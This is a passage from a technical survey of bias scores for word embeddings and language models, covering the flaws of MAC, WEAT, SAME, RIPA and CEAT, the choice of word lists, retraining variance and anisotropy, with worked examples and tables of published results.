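Manzini and colleagues report a *p*-value from a paired t-test for each debiased score. The test pairs each average distance S(*t*, *A*ⱼ) before debiasing with its value afterwards, to judge whether the average change is too large to attribute to random variation among the pairs. In their six comparisons, covering two debiasing methods and three topics, the *p*-values range from about 2 × 10⁻¹² to 0.03. They conclude that their approach "decreases bias".

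The test supports only the narrower claim that the distances changed on average. If every distance in an embedding grew by almost exactly 0.05, the *p*-value would be tiny, but *mosque* would still be closer than *church* to *violent*, by almost the same margin as before.

The t-test can also miss an improvement. Moving from the first row of the table above to the last would remove every difference between the two groups. The four distances would go from 0.7, 1, 1 and 0.7 to 0.85 each. Two would rise by 0.15 and two would fall by 0.15, so the average change would be zero and the test would show no effect.

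Replacing every vector with random numbers would give a MAC near 1 and a tiny *p*-value, because random vectors with hundreds of entries are almost at right angles to one another, but the embedding would be useless. To check that their method had not done similar damage, Manzini and colleagues tested the debiased vectors on other language tasks, such as recognizing names and labelling parts of speech. Performance changed little, which suggests that the embedding was still usable but does not make the t-test a test of fairness.

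### Two formal requirements

The examples so far show individual failures, but Schröder and colleagues tried to state in general what a bias score must do before anyone uses it to compare models or judge debiasing. Their attribute lists represent the groups (such as female and male words), and their target words are ones that should be neutral, such as job titles. This reverses the roles in Manzini and colleagues' example, but MAC only averages similarities, so the swap doesn't affect the argument.

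By their definition, one biased word is enough to make a whole set of target words biased, and from this they derive two requirements:

- A score is *unbiased-trustworthy* if it takes its "no bias" value when every target word is equally similar to all the groups, and only then.
- A score is *magnitude-comparable* if its highest and lowest possible values, for a given number of target words, do not depend on the attribute words.

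The first requirement ensures that a score indicating no bias can be trusted, and the second ensures that scores from different models have the same range. WEAT's association score for a single word meets the first requirement but has no fixed range, while its effect size *d* has a fixed range but can be zero when individual words are strongly biased.

An example from the 2021 draft shows why MAC is unreliable. It uses one target word, *secretary*, and two attribute lists, one containing only *she* and the other only *he*. Suppose the vectors for *she* and *he* point in opposite directions. If *secretary* is at 60 degrees to *she*, it is at 120 degrees to *he*, so the cosines are 0.5 and −0.5 and MAC is 1. *Secretary* is closer to *she*, but MAC would be 1 at any angle.

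The second half of the proof is closer to real embeddings, in which *she* and *he* are used similarly and so have similar vectors. If the angle between them is 60 degrees and *secretary* lies exactly in the middle, both cosines are 0.87 and MAC is 0.13. That score looks like extreme bias even though the word favours neither gender. Even if MAC was never meant to measure favouring, a low score does not show that a model treats groups differently, which is what most people mean by bias.

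It is less obvious whether MAC is magnitude-comparable. The draft claims that it is when there are fewer attribute words than embedding dimensions, since some vectors are then at right angles to all the attributes. Its proof wrongly treats the score of these vectors as one of MAC's extremes, when it is 1, the middle of the range. The 2024 paper analyses WEAT and another score but not MAC, so it neither repeats nor corrects the claim.

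The algebra above settles the matter. For a single target word, MAC is 1 minus the length of *m* times the cosine between the word and *m*, so it can range from 1 − ‖*m*‖ to 1 + ‖*m*‖. The length of *m* depends on the attribute words. With *she* and *he* at 60 degrees, it is 0.87 and MAC can be anything from 0.13 to 1.87. At 120 degrees, it is 0.5 and the range shrinks to between 0.5 and 1.5. A MAC of 0.6 would be about halfway from 1 to the minimum in the first model and close to the minimum in the second. By the definition that Schröder and colleagues give, MAC is therefore not magnitude-comparable:

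| Score | Trustworthy | Magnitude-comparable |
|---|---|---|
| WEAT association score of one word | Yes | No |
| WEAT effect size *d* | No | Yes |
| MAC | No | No |

The draft ends its analysis by arguing "against using the MAC score at all". That seems right for claims about differences between groups. MAC with control words could still help answer the narrower question of whether a set of words has moved away from a list of stereotypes.

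### Alternatives that compare the groups

*What are the biases in my word embedding?* (Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2018) offers an alternative by extending WEAT to *n* groups, each with its own attribute list. The extended score subtracts the average of all groups from each group's average vector, and does the same for the attribute lists. It then takes the dot product of each group's difference with its own list's difference and adds up the results. When all vectors have length 1, this equals the sum of each group's similarity to its own list, minus 1/*n* of the sum of the similarities between every group and every list.

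In the table of invented cases, this score is 0.3 for the stereotyped pattern, −0.3 for the reversed one and 0 for the other two. Unlike MAC, it shows the direction of the bias, but like WEAT it doesn't detect when one group attracts every stereotype. It still reduces *n*² similarities to a single number, and a strong stereotype about one group can offset the lack of one about another. It also has no fixed maximum, because it isn't divided by a measure of spread.

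Schröder, Schulz and Hammer (2022), in *The SAME Score*, designed theirs to meet both requirements. SAME stands for Scoring Association Means of Word Embeddings. With two groups, it divides WEAT's association score by its maximum in that model, the distance between the two attribute lists' averages, *â*₁ and *â*₂:

*b*(*t*) = s(*t*, *A*₁, *A*₂) / ‖*â*₁ − *â*₂‖ = cos(*t*, *â*₁ − *â*₂)

The result is the cosine between the word and a line running from one group to the other, so it lies between −1 and 1. SAME is the average of its absolute value over all the target words, so opposite biases can't cancel out, and the score is zero only if every target word is neutral. *Secretary* gets 0.5 in the case where *she* and *he* point in opposite directions, and 0 when it is halfway between them. MAC instead treats the word as unbiased in the first case and biased in the second.

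For more than two groups, one group serves as the reference, and a line runs from it to each of the others. The method removes any overlap between these lines so that they are all at right angles, then calculates the word's cosine with each. The word's bias is the square root of the sum of the squared cosines. An analyst can also use the separate cosines to see which groups a word leans towards, but each is relative to the reference group, and where two lines overlapped, the shared part counts only towards the earlier one.

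SAME fixes MAC's problem with cancellation but still lacks a baseline. Absolute values don't cancel out when averaged, so even meaningless variation produces a positive score. In an embedding with 300 dimensions, words pointing in random directions would get a SAME of about 0.05 with two groups and 0.11 with five. These chance values fall as the number of dimensions rises, so a small difference between two models' scores could come from different chance values alone, even though the theoretical range is the same in every model.

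Taking absolute values also discards the direction of the bias. If *engineer* leans female and *nurse* leans male, SAME is as high as for the usual stereotype. In their 2021 draft, Schröder and colleagues proposed reporting two more numbers when there are two groups. The mean of the signed scores, which they call skew, shows whether the words as a whole lean towards one group. The standard deviation, which they call stereotype, shows how much the words' leanings differ. Two jobs that both score 0.2 have a skew of 0.2 and a stereotype of 0. If one of them scores −0.2 instead, the skew is 0 and the stereotype is 0.2, but SAME is still 0.2.

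Losing the direction of bias may matter in practice. Schröder and colleagues compared pairs of language models with especially high or low bias in their behaviour, and checked whether each score identified the more biased model. SAME did so more often than WEAT, or its version for several groups, in six of eight experiments. But in an experiment on gendered sentences, SAME identified the more biased model only 17% of the time, while WEAT did so every time. Schröder and colleagues suggest that WEAT did well there because the sentences tested the same stereotypes as its word lists, in the same direction, while SAME also counts a reversed stereotype as bias.

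## Choosing the word lists

A bias score depends on the words chosen to represent each concept. For example, *executive* and *management* may represent careers, and a few first names may represent a whole population. Choosing different words can change the size of the score or reverse its sign.

### One word per list

The problem is at its most extreme when each target list contains a single word. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, prove that *d* is then always 2 or −2. With no variation inside the lists, nothing brings it below its maximum, however small the gap is. (With *n* − 1 as the divisor, *d* is always 1.41 or −1.41.)

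They then picked attribute words that make neutral nouns look gendered:

| Target words | Attribute words | Gap | *d* | First target, compared with the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *door*, *curtain* | *masculine*, *feminine* | 0.021 | 2 | more male |
| *door*, *curtain* | *girlish*, *boyish* | −0.042 | −2 | more male |
| *door*, *curtain* | *woman*, *man* | 0.071 | 2 | more female |
| *dog*, *cat* | *masculine*, *feminine* | 0.063 | 2 | more male |
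| *dog*, *cat* | *actress*, *actor* | −0.075 | −2 | more male |
| *dog*, *cat* | *womanly*, *manly* | 0.001 | 2 | more female |

The last column follows from the sign of the gap. Ethayarajh and colleagues label the negative results inconclusive because WEAT's significance test is one-sided. The table shows that *masculine* and *man* are not interchangeable, even though both seem to stand for the same concept. It doesn't show that published effect sizes are meaningless, since none of the standard tests uses one-word lists.

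### RIPA, an alternative with its own word pairs

Ethayarajh and colleagues propose a replacement, the relational inner product association (RIPA). For a word *w* and a pair such as *man* (*x*) and *woman* (*y*), it is

RIPA(*w*) = *w* · (*x* − *y*) / ‖*x* − *y*‖

Like SAME, RIPA measures how far a word lies along a line from one group to the other, but it keeps the vectors' original lengths. With several word pairs, the line follows the main direction shared by the differences between the words in each pair.

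Vector lengths matter because they depend on how common a word is. Under idealized conditions, a word that is equally likely to occur near *man* and near *woman* has the same dot product with both. Cosine similarity divides each dot product by the lengths of its two vectors, so the cosines are equal only if *man* and *woman* are equally common. RIPA avoids this division. In word2vec, under the same conditions, it is proportional to the logarithm of how many times likelier the word is to occur near *man* than near *woman*.

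This link to word counts let Ethayarajh and colleagues compare the vectors with the Wikipedia text they were trained on. Based on the counts, *nurse* should have had a RIPA of −0.190 (negative values mean female), but its vector had −1.047. Across 68 stereotyped words, the average strength of the gender association rose from 0.253 in the text to 0.450 in the vectors, while for 200 randomly chosen neutral words it hardly changed (0.125 and 0.119). Word2vec appears to exaggerate stereotypes without making neutral words more gendered.

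RIPA has no significance test because the vectors do not record how often two words occurred together. Ethayarajh and colleagues also argue that the choice of word pair hardly matters and that replacing *man* and *woman* with *king* and *queen* would have a negligible effect.

### Changing the pair, the plural or the capital letter

Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, tested that claim on word2vec vectors trained on Google News. Switching to *king* and *queen* reversed the direction of RIPA for 91 of 320 professions (28%).

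Their main experiment scored the same professions with ten gender pairs, including *she*/*he*, *mother*/*father* and *gal*/*guy*. The measures were RIPA, WEAT's association score with one attribute word per list, and a count of male- and female-leaning words among a word's 100 nearest neighbours. With the association score, the ten pairs agreed only moderately on whether a profession leans male or female (a kappa of 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). Kappa was 0.42 for RIPA and 0.29 for the neighbour count. With the association score and RIPA, only about a quarter of the professions leaned the same way for all ten pairs. For example, *surgeon* leans male under RIPA with *she*/*he* but female with *woman*/*man*.

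Switching pairs also moved a profession's score by at least one standard deviation in about two thirds of cases, calculated from the scores of about 48,000 common words. This suggests that the reversals are not all small changes in scores close to zero.

Much of the instability comes from the angles between the directions that different gender pairs define. Two such directions have an average cosine of 0.5, so they are typically about 60 degrees apart. That is close for an embedding, but a random vector would still lean male on one and female on the other one time in three.

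The form of a word also affects the scores. With *she*/*he*, *surgeon* scores as male and *surgeons* as female. When Zhang and colleagues capitalized *gal* and *guy*, the resulting gender classifications of the professions agreed with those from the lowercase pair barely more often than chance (kappa = 0.03).

Zhang and colleagues also compared the association score with the known gender of 26 animal words, such as *lioness* and *rooster*, and found an average agreement (kappa) of 0.42. This check is somewhat unfair because the list counts *dog* as male and *duck* as female, although people use both words for either sex. Agreement was lower, at 0.17, for 58 trait words that a 1974 psychological inventory classed as masculine or feminine. Agreement on these traits was highest with the pair *mother*/*father* (0.45) and close to chance with *woman*/*man* (0.07).

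These experiments used one pair at a time, whereas WEAT averages over a list. *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures* (Du, Fang and Nguyen, 2021) examined 23 gender pairs together, in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and on two Reddit forums. The consistency measure was Cronbach's alpha, which psychologists use to check whether a questionnaire's items measure the same thing. Alpha was above 0.7, the usual threshold for acceptable consistency, for the 23 pairs and for most of the target lists.

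That is reassuring about the average but less so about the individual pairs, because alpha rises with the number of items. With 23 equally variable pairs, an average correlation of 0.09 between them is enough for alpha to reach 0.7. Consistency also depended on the text. WEAT's list of mathematics words was consistent in a forum about science but often not in one about history.

### Whether the measures agree

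Du and colleagues also compared the same three measures as Zhang and colleagues, and concluded that the measures generally fail to agree. Yet the measures' scores for target words had correlations of 0.84 to 0.92. Both findings can be true because the consistency statistic penalizes differences in scale and correlation doesn't. All three measures would therefore rank words by gender similarly, but the sizes of their scores are not interchangeable.

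Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that, for RIPA and the association score, the choice of gender pair affected the direction of measured bias more than the choice of formula did. With the same pair, the two measures agreed at an average kappa of 0.83, far higher than either measure's agreement with itself across pairs.

In *Bias Silhouette Analysis*, Spliethöver and Wachsmuth (2021) tested whether a score can distinguish a biased embedding from an unbiased one when some of the listed words are missing. They used GloVe as the biased model and Numberbatch, which its developers had debiased, as the unbiased one. They started with a few random words, extended the lists step by step and calculated the score at each length. They repeated this process 100 times.

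Their accuracy measure is 0.5 if the two models get the same average score and 1 if the scores are as far apart as possible. WEAT reached 0.60 or 0.61 for ethnicity and gender and 0.54 for religion. On WEAT's scale, 0.60 is an average difference of about 0.4 in *d*, and 0.54 is a difference of about 0.16. These differences seem small for a notoriously biased model and a debiased one, but nobody knows how biased either model is, and Spliethöver and Wachsmuth acknowledge that the two may differ less than they assumed.

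Their results on stability don't depend on that assumption. When they varied the religious terms in GloVe, the highest and lowest *d* of the 100 runs differed by about 1.2 on average, nearly a third of WEAT's range. The difference was only about 0.1 when they varied the positive and negative words instead. Those lists contained thousands of words, while the lists of religious terms were far shorter.

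### Where published lists come from

Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 word lists from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. Seven papers reused lists from earlier bias research, seven extracted words from the text they were studying, six borrowed from the social sciences, and five chose words by hand. Fewer used dictionaries, crowdworkers or population records, and several combined sources. The papers often gave no reasons for choosing particular words, and in one case Antoniak and Mimno could not find the complete lists.

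Some lists contain the association they are meant to detect. A list for domestic work includes *mom* and *mum*, so women will be close to domestic work in any embedding. A list of unpleasant words includes *jail*, *poverty* and *cancer*. If a newspaper accurately reports that poverty is more common in one ethnic group, that group's names may move towards the "unpleasant" words even if the newspaper prints nothing hostile.

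Other lists barely distinguish the groups. Two lists of surnames, meant to represent Black and white Americans, both contain *Harris* and *Robinson*. Antoniak and Mimno drew a line between the two lists in an embedding, ranked the whole vocabulary along it and measured the gap between the lists' average ranks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the surnames scored 0.05, compared with 0.93 for career and family words.

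They also imagined a scholar asking whether book reviews portray women more negatively in one genre than in another. They compared six published lists of female words with the average of a list of unpleasant words. All six lists gave similar results for reviews of romance novels, but for reviews of history and biography the results varied so much that the answer depended on the list. One of the six consisted of stereotypically female occupations, such as *nanny* and *socialite*, which are a poor stand-in for women in general.

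### Word frequency as a rival explanation

A group's words may be close to unpleasant words simply because both are rare. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* that frequency alone can produce a bias score. They shuffled all the words of the English Wikipedia at random, which kept each word's frequency but removed its context, and with it any stereotype. In both GloVe and word2vec vectors trained on the shuffled text, common words still leaned male, with large effects for words that occurred more than about 10,000 times. In GloVe, rare words leaned female.

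The likely reason is that *he* occurs 11.8 million times in Wikipedia and *she* 3.5 million. Embeddings place words of similar frequency near one another, so the most common words end up closer to the male list.

As an alternative, Valentini and colleagues counted how often a word occurs near female words and near male words, and took the logarithm of the ratio of the two rates. In the shuffled text, this measure leaned slightly male at every word frequency, with no clear trend across frequencies. However, it is noisy for rare words and misses indirect associations, such as those between synonyms that never occur together.

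In a companion experiment, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022, *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings and Its Impact on Bias*) deleted random sentences containing *he* until about 10,000 occurrences of the word were left, while the frequency of *she* hardly changed. The remaining sentences were as stereotyped as before, but in GloVe, *war* and *battle* scored as more female than *hostess*, and *lioness* scored as more male than *wrestler*. Ethnicity and wealth scores shifted in much the same way when the team changed the frequency of *european* or *poor*.

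Cutting the frequency of *he* by a factor of a thousand creates a far larger difference than any between pronouns in ordinary text. Large differences in frequency are more plausible for names. People also use positive words more often than negative ones, so a rare name may be near the unpleasant words only because it is rare.

van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, found signs of this in tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas. They adapted an embedding to each area and ran WEAT with the names and the pleasant and unpleasant words from the 2017 study. Areas with higher WEAT scores also had higher average racial bias on the IAT, with a correlation of 0.23. Oddly, they had less racial resentment in surveys (−0.19) and less residential segregation (−0.19).

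Black names are rarer in tweets from areas where fewer Black people live. When van Loon and colleagues controlled for the share of Black names among all occurrences of the listed names, the relationship between WEAT and the IAT fell to 0.06, and none of the five relationships they studied remained statistically significant. They conclude that WEAT was mostly a noisy measure of how rare the names were. The evidence for this is weaker for segregation, where the coefficient stayed at −0.12, the same as with ordinary demographic controls.

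This doesn't prove that frequency explains the racial bias that Caliskan and colleagues found in GloVe embeddings, which were trained on far more text with a different algorithm. But a study that uses names should report how often each one occurs. Valentini and colleagues recommend, where possible, choosing lists with similar average frequencies or duplicating documents before training to balance the frequencies.

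### The case for borrowed lists

Ethayarajh and colleagues could make *door* look male or female because they were free to search for suitable attribute words. Caliskan and colleagues had much less freedom because they used existing word lists. This makes their ten results in the expected direction much stronger evidence than if they had selected the words to produce those results.

Shared lists also make results easier to check. Spliethöver and Wachsmuth wrote their own WEAT program and reproduced the original results almost perfectly, but could not do the same for another bias score because they did not find its word lists.

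Antoniak and Mimno object that borrowing a list "does not absolve researchers from examining and validating seeds" (their term for the listed words). Fixing a list in advance prevents researchers from choosing words after seeing the scores, but it doesn't correct a flaw that the words share, such as the rarity of a group's names. Psychologists chose their words for people to read on a screen, so the words' frequency in web text was not a concern. Researchers who study a new language or stereotype may have no suitable list to borrow, but they can still publish their own lists before calculating any scores.

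### Checking a list

The first step is to write down a justification for each word before looking at its score. The justification should cover the word's main sense in the training text, its frequency and form, and whether it already refers to one of the groups. *Mom* would fail as a word for domestic work because it already refers to women, and *Will* would be a risky male name in lowercased text because it would look the same as the verb.

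The next step is to leave out one word at a time and recalculate. Suppose a test compares four science words with four arts words, and positive association scores mean closer to male words. In this invented example, the scores are 0.02 for *physics*, 0.01 for *chemistry*, −0.01 for *astronomy* and 0.10 for *engineering*. The arts words score 0.01 for *poetry*, 0 for *sculpture*, 0.01 for *drama* and −0.02 for *dance*. With *n* as the divisor, the results are:

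| Word left out | Gap between the means | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.030 | 0.88 |
| *engineering* | 0.007 | 0.52 |
| *dance* | 0.023 | 0.69 |
| *sculpture* | 0.030 | 0.83 |
| *physics*, *poetry* or *drama* | 0.033 | 0.91 |
| *chemistry* | 0.037 | 1.00 |
| *astronomy* | 0.043 | 1.23 |

Removing *engineering* shrinks the gap by 78% but lowers *d* by only 40%, because this unusual word had also increased the standard deviation. Reporting only *d* would understate how much the result depends on one word, so the gap belongs in the table too.

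A word that strongly affects the score may still belong in the list. Engineering may really be the most stereotyped of the four subjects, and deleting it after seeing the result would be cherry-picking. The embedding associates engineering with men, but there is little evidence that it does the same for science in general.

Leaving out one word at a time can miss cases where two words matter together, so it helps to draw random sublists as well. This example is small enough to try every combination. With three words from each list, *d* ranges from 0 (without *engineering* and *dance*) to 1.23. With two from each, it ranges from −1.15 to 1.69 and is positive in 30 of the 36 combinations. Shorter lists vary more, so the sublist length must be reported with the range. The same checks apply to the attribute words.

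Sublists can't reveal a flaw that all the words share, so Antoniak and Mimno also recommend comparing the result with alternative lists. A full report of the invented test would give *d* as 0.88, with a range of 0.52 to 1.23 when one word is left out and 0 to 1.23 for sublists of three, followed by the values from any alternative lists.

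## Checking the model, the contexts and the training run

A bias score can change a great deal even when the word lists stay the same. In a contextual model, the score depends on the sentences around the words and on which vector the analyst extracts from them. In a static embedding, it depends partly on random numbers used in training. In both, it also depends on how all the vectors are spread out in space.

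### Template sentences

WEAT needs one vector per word, but a contextual model produces a vector for a word only when the word appears in some text. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May et al., 2019) introduced the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which puts each listed word into short templates that add as little meaning as possible, such as "This is ..." and "... is here", and runs WEAT on the vectors of whole sentences. Many models produce a separate vector for each token, so the analyst has to average them or pick one, usually the first or the last. A test built on eight names still covers only those eight, even if several templates turn them into dozens of sentences.

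Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, kept the templates but used only the vector of the inserted word, because a sentence vector mixes that word with the rest of the sentence. Both versions are easy to repeat, but people rarely write sentences like the templates, so the scores may not hold for the text that a model usually processes.

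### CEAT and its 10,000 effect sizes

In *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, Guo and Caliskan (2020) used real sentences instead. Their Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) collects Reddit comments from 2014 that contain the listed words and computes each word's vector in each comment. It then picks one vector per word at random, calculates *d*, and repeats this 10,000 times. With five words in each of the four lists and only two sentences per word, there are 2²⁰ possible combinations, or more than a million.

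CEAT combines the effect sizes with a random-effects model, a method that medical researchers use to pool studies whose true results may differ:

combined effect size = sum of *v*ᵢ*d*ᵢ / sum of *v*ᵢ, where *v*ᵢ = 1 / (*V*ᵢ + σ²)

Here *d*ᵢ is the effect size of sample *i*, *V*ᵢ is the variance of the association scores within that sample, and σ² is the estimated variance of the effect sizes between samples. Association scores are small differences between cosines, so *V*ᵢ is probably much smaller than σ² in most cases. When it is, the weights are almost equal and the combined effect size is close to a plain average.

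Guo and Caliskan tested four language models from 2018 and 2019, each in two ways. In one, every model got its own random sentences. In the other, all four models got the same sentences. These are some of the combined effect sizes, with the result for random sentences first:

| Test | ELMo | BERT | GPT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasantness | 1.40 / 1.35 | 0.97 / 0.64 | 1.04 / 1.01 | 0.14 / 0.21 |
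| European-American and African-American names (32 per list), pleasantness | 0.49 / 0.47 | 0.44 / 0.31 | −0.11 / −0.10 | −0.19 / 0.09 |
| Male and female names, career and family | 1.27 / 1.31 | 0.92 / 0.41 | 0.19 / 0.11 | 0.36 / 0.34 |
| Science and arts, male and female words | 0.33 / 0.51 | −0.07 / 0.17 | 0.26 / 0.35 | −0.16 / −0.05 |
| Mental and physical diseases, temporary and permanent | 1.00 / 1.01 | 0.53 / 0.40 | 0.08 / −0.23 | 0.10 / −0.21 |

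They conclude that ELMo is the most biased of the four and GPT-2 the least, and they describe the two sets of scores as close. The scores are close for most of the ELMo results, but BERT's career effect falls by more than half when the sentences change, and four effects in the table change sign. Averaging over 10,000 samples evidently doesn't remove the influence of the input sentences.

Nearly all of these results have a *p*-value below 10⁻³⁰, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the standard error of the combined effect shrinks as the number of samples grows, and the analyst chooses that number. If the effect sizes have a standard deviation of 0.5, an average of 0.02 is four standard errors from zero with 10,000 samples but 1.3 with 1,000. Five of Guo and Caliskan's tests were significant with 10,000 samples and not with 1,000. More samples make the average over contexts more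 precise, but the samples reuse the same few names.

The combined effect size also leaves out how much the effect varies across contexts, although measuring that variation was the reason for sampling them. An average near zero could mean that the association is weak in every context, or strong in some and reversed in others. Guo and Caliskan found that effect sizes varied most in GPT-2, the model with the lowest averages, so its low scores don't show that the stereotypes are absent in every context.

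Their histograms of the 10,000 values restore this information, but they don't show which contexts produced which values. CEAT draws each word's sentence independently, so a single effect size may combine a name from a discussion of football with a pleasant word from a recipe. To find out where a stereotype appears, a researcher would have to sort the sentences by topic and compare the scores.

### Small decisions and a coding error

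Husse and Spitz (2022), in *Mind Your Bias*, reran these methods on five models and varied one decision at a time. Their results for names and careers in ELMo show how much the code can matter:

| Method | *d* in the original study | *d* in the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| SEAT with sentence vectors | −0.38 | 1.38 |
| Templates with word vectors | −0.10 | 1.41 |
| CEAT | 1.31 | 1.43 |

The original SEAT program had extracted ELMo's vectors for characters instead of words, and Tan and Celis had built on the same code. After Husse and Spitz corrected the error, the results of three methods, which had seemed to contradict one another, were almost the same.

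Across eight tests, the scores from sentence vectors and word vectors had a correlation of 0.84 in ELMo but −0.44 in BERT. In a test that compared the names of European-American men and African-American women using stereotypes about each group, BERT's effect size was −0.53 with sentence vectors and 1.49 with word vectors. Husse and Spitz recommend word vectors because they are closer to the original WEAT and because sentence vectors gave weaker effects overall.

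The choice between representing a group by names and by terms such as *woman* often changed the result, but neither option gave consistently higher scores. Template sentences produced larger effects on average than Reddit comments, but Reddit comments produced significant effects more often. When a model split a long word into pieces, the way the researchers combined the pieces' vectors made little difference.

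Even shortening an attribute can affect the score. Guo and Caliskan had shortened *fried-chicken*, a stereotype about African-American women, to *chicken*. When Husse and Spitz used the full versions of such compounds, the CEAT score for that test in GPT-2 went from −0.19 to 0.48. They attribute the change of sign to the compounds.

### How a small shift can reverse the sign

In principle, a change of wording can reverse the sign of *d* while barely moving the vectors. In an invented example, one group's mean cosines are 0.25 with pleasant words and 0.24 with unpleasant ones, and the other group's are 0.24 and 0.25. The groups' mean association scores (pleasant minus unpleasant) therefore differ by 0.02. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.016, *d* is 1.25. If a prompt (standard wording added around each word) then moves every mean cosine by 0.01, so that the two groups swap values,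 and the standard deviation stays the same, *d* becomes −1.25.

Printing the four mean cosines next to *d* would show how little had changed. It would also help with the opposite problem, where two tests can have similarly large effect sizes even though the biases behind them differ. Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe (2024) describe this problem in *ML-EAT*, a paper on reporting associations at several levels.

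### Retraining on the same text

Static embeddings don't depend on context, but training them still involves chance. Algorithms such as GloVe start with random vectors and adjust them in many small steps, usually going through the data in random order. Two runs on identical text therefore end with different vectors. Much of the difference is harmless because it amounts to rotating the whole embedding, which leaves every cosine unchanged, but the rest changes the cosines somewhat.

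George, Chew and Needell (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings*, are unusual in reporting this variation. They trained GloVe ten times on the same collection of web text and gave the lowest, median and highest result:

| Test | Lowest *d* | Median *d* | Highest *d* | Range of *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and arts, male and female words | 0.57 | 0.90 | 1.08 | 0.016 to 0.144 |
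| Science and arts, male and female words | 0.74 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 0.005 to 0.082 |
| Male and female names, career and family | 1.73 | 1.77 | 1.79 | below 0.001 |

A researcher who trained a single embedding could have reported a significant stereotype about mathematics or failed to find one, depending on luck.

Scores on the career test vary far less than those on the mathematics test, partly because they are so close to the maximum of 2. On Cohen's scale, which has no maximum, the career results run from about 3.4 to 4.0 and the mathematics results from about 0.6 to 1.3. These ranges are almost equally wide, at 0.57 and 0.69. The career stereotype still shows clearly after every retraining, but its measured strength changes.

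This variation matters most when researchers compare embeddings. After George and colleagues applied their own debiasing method, the effect size for mathematics ranged from −0.09 to 0.57 over ten runs. Comparing one original embedding with one debiased embedding could therefore have shown anything from no improvement to a fall of 1.17. The medians, 0.90 before debiasing and 0.20 after, are much better evidence that the score really fell.

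Manoj and colleagues retrained their Hindi embedding on modified text and took a fall in the score from 1.34 to 1.29 as a sign of success. In all three tests above, retraining alone moved the score by more than that. Hindi text and other word lists may behave differently, but without repeated runs nobody can tell whether the modified text had any effect.

Ten GloVe runs took George and colleagues about 25 hours of computing. Few researchers could afford to retrain a large language model ten times, so scores for such models usually come from a single training run.

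### Resampled documents and sparse counts

Researchers use a document bootstrap to measure how much the result depends on the particular documents in the collection, which retraining on the same text doesn't show. They draw documents at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, then train a new embedding and repeat. A word's vector will vary a lot if most of its occurrences come from a few documents.

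Vallebueno, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings*, propose a cheaper method, GloVe-V, for a different kind of uncertainty. GloVe fits a word's vector *w*ᵢ to the number of times *X*ᵢⱼ that the word occurs near each other word *j*:

log *X*ᵢⱼ ≈ *w*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ + *b*ᵢ + *c*ⱼ

The *v*ⱼ are a second set of vectors, which represent words as neighbours, and *b*ᵢ and *c*ⱼ are constants. If everything except *w*ᵢ stays fixed, finding *w*ᵢ is an ordinary weighted regression, and the standard theory of regression gives its uncertainty:

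Cov(*w*ᵢ) = σᵢ² × [sum over *j* of *f*(*X*ᵢⱼ) *v*ⱼ*v*ⱼᵀ]⁻¹

The first factor, σᵢ², measures how badly the vector fits the word's counts. The sum in brackets grows with each neighbour, weighted by *f* so that rare pairs count less. Its inverse shrinks as the sum grows, so words with little data get large uncertainties. To get an interval for a bias score, the analyst draws many random versions of each vector from this distribution and recalculates the score each time, without retraining.

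The bootstrap and GloVe-V can give different results for the same word. If many documents use a rare word in the same way, its vector will look stable in a bootstrap because every sample contains similar counts, but GloVe-V can still show that those counts estimate its vector imprecisely.

Vallebueno and colleagues applied GloVe-V to a collection of American texts from 1900 to 1999. The WEAT effect size was higher for names and careers than for either test on school subjects. It was significantly higher than the effect size for mathematics and arts (*p* < 0.001), but not significantly higher than the one for science and arts (*p* = 0.11), so the data don't support ranking all three stereotypes by *d*. The significant result means only that sparse counts are unlikely to explain that difference. The career test uses names as targets and the other two use subjects, so the scores are standardized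 by the spread of different words.

They also measured how close Asian surnames are to words such as *devious* and *bizarre*, compared with white surnames. The most common Asian surnames showed the highest bias, probably because many of them belong to historical figures such as Mao. Earlier studies had dropped rare surnames, but GloVe-V let the team keep them and show the extra uncertainty. When they repeated the measurement for each decade, they found no significant trend, which is a reason for caution when inferring social change from a series of scores.

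GloVe-V works only for GloVe, and only for words with more distinct neighbours than the vectors have dimensions. In a collection of *New York Times* articles, 36% of the vocabulary met this condition with 300 dimensions and 96% with 50. GloVe-V also treats the documents, the training settings and the neighbour vectors *v*ⱼ as fixed, so its intervals are probably too narrow to reflect the total uncertainty.

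### When all vectors point the same way

The last source of error is the geometry of the whole space. In some models, the vectors cluster in a few directions, a property called anisotropy. Ono and colleagues sampled 2,000 vectors from each of seven models and calculated the cosine between every pair. The mean cosine was 0.06 in word2vec, 0.82 in BERT and 0.997 in GPT-2, so almost any two GPT-2 vectors are nearly parallel.

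Because MAC has no baseline, two arbitrary word lists in GPT-2 would get a score of about 0.003, which looks like extreme bias.

WEAT's *d* stays the same if crowding raises every cosine by the same amount or shrinks every difference by the same factor, but crowding can distort it when some words are affected more than others.

An invented example with two-entry vectors shows how. The second entry represents pleasantness, and the first represents something irrelevant but much larger. The pleasant attribute is (10, 1) and the unpleasant one is (10, −1). A target word at (10, 1) has an association score of 0.020, while one at (5, 1) has a score of 0.039. Their pleasantness entries are identical, but the second word's score is about twice as high because its irrelevant entry is smaller. If such words are concentrated in one target list, the distortion can create or hide a bias.

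Ono and colleagues correct for anisotropy with a method called ZCA whitening, which has four steps:

1. Collect up to 100,000 reference vectors from the model, using Wikipedia text, and calculate their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ.
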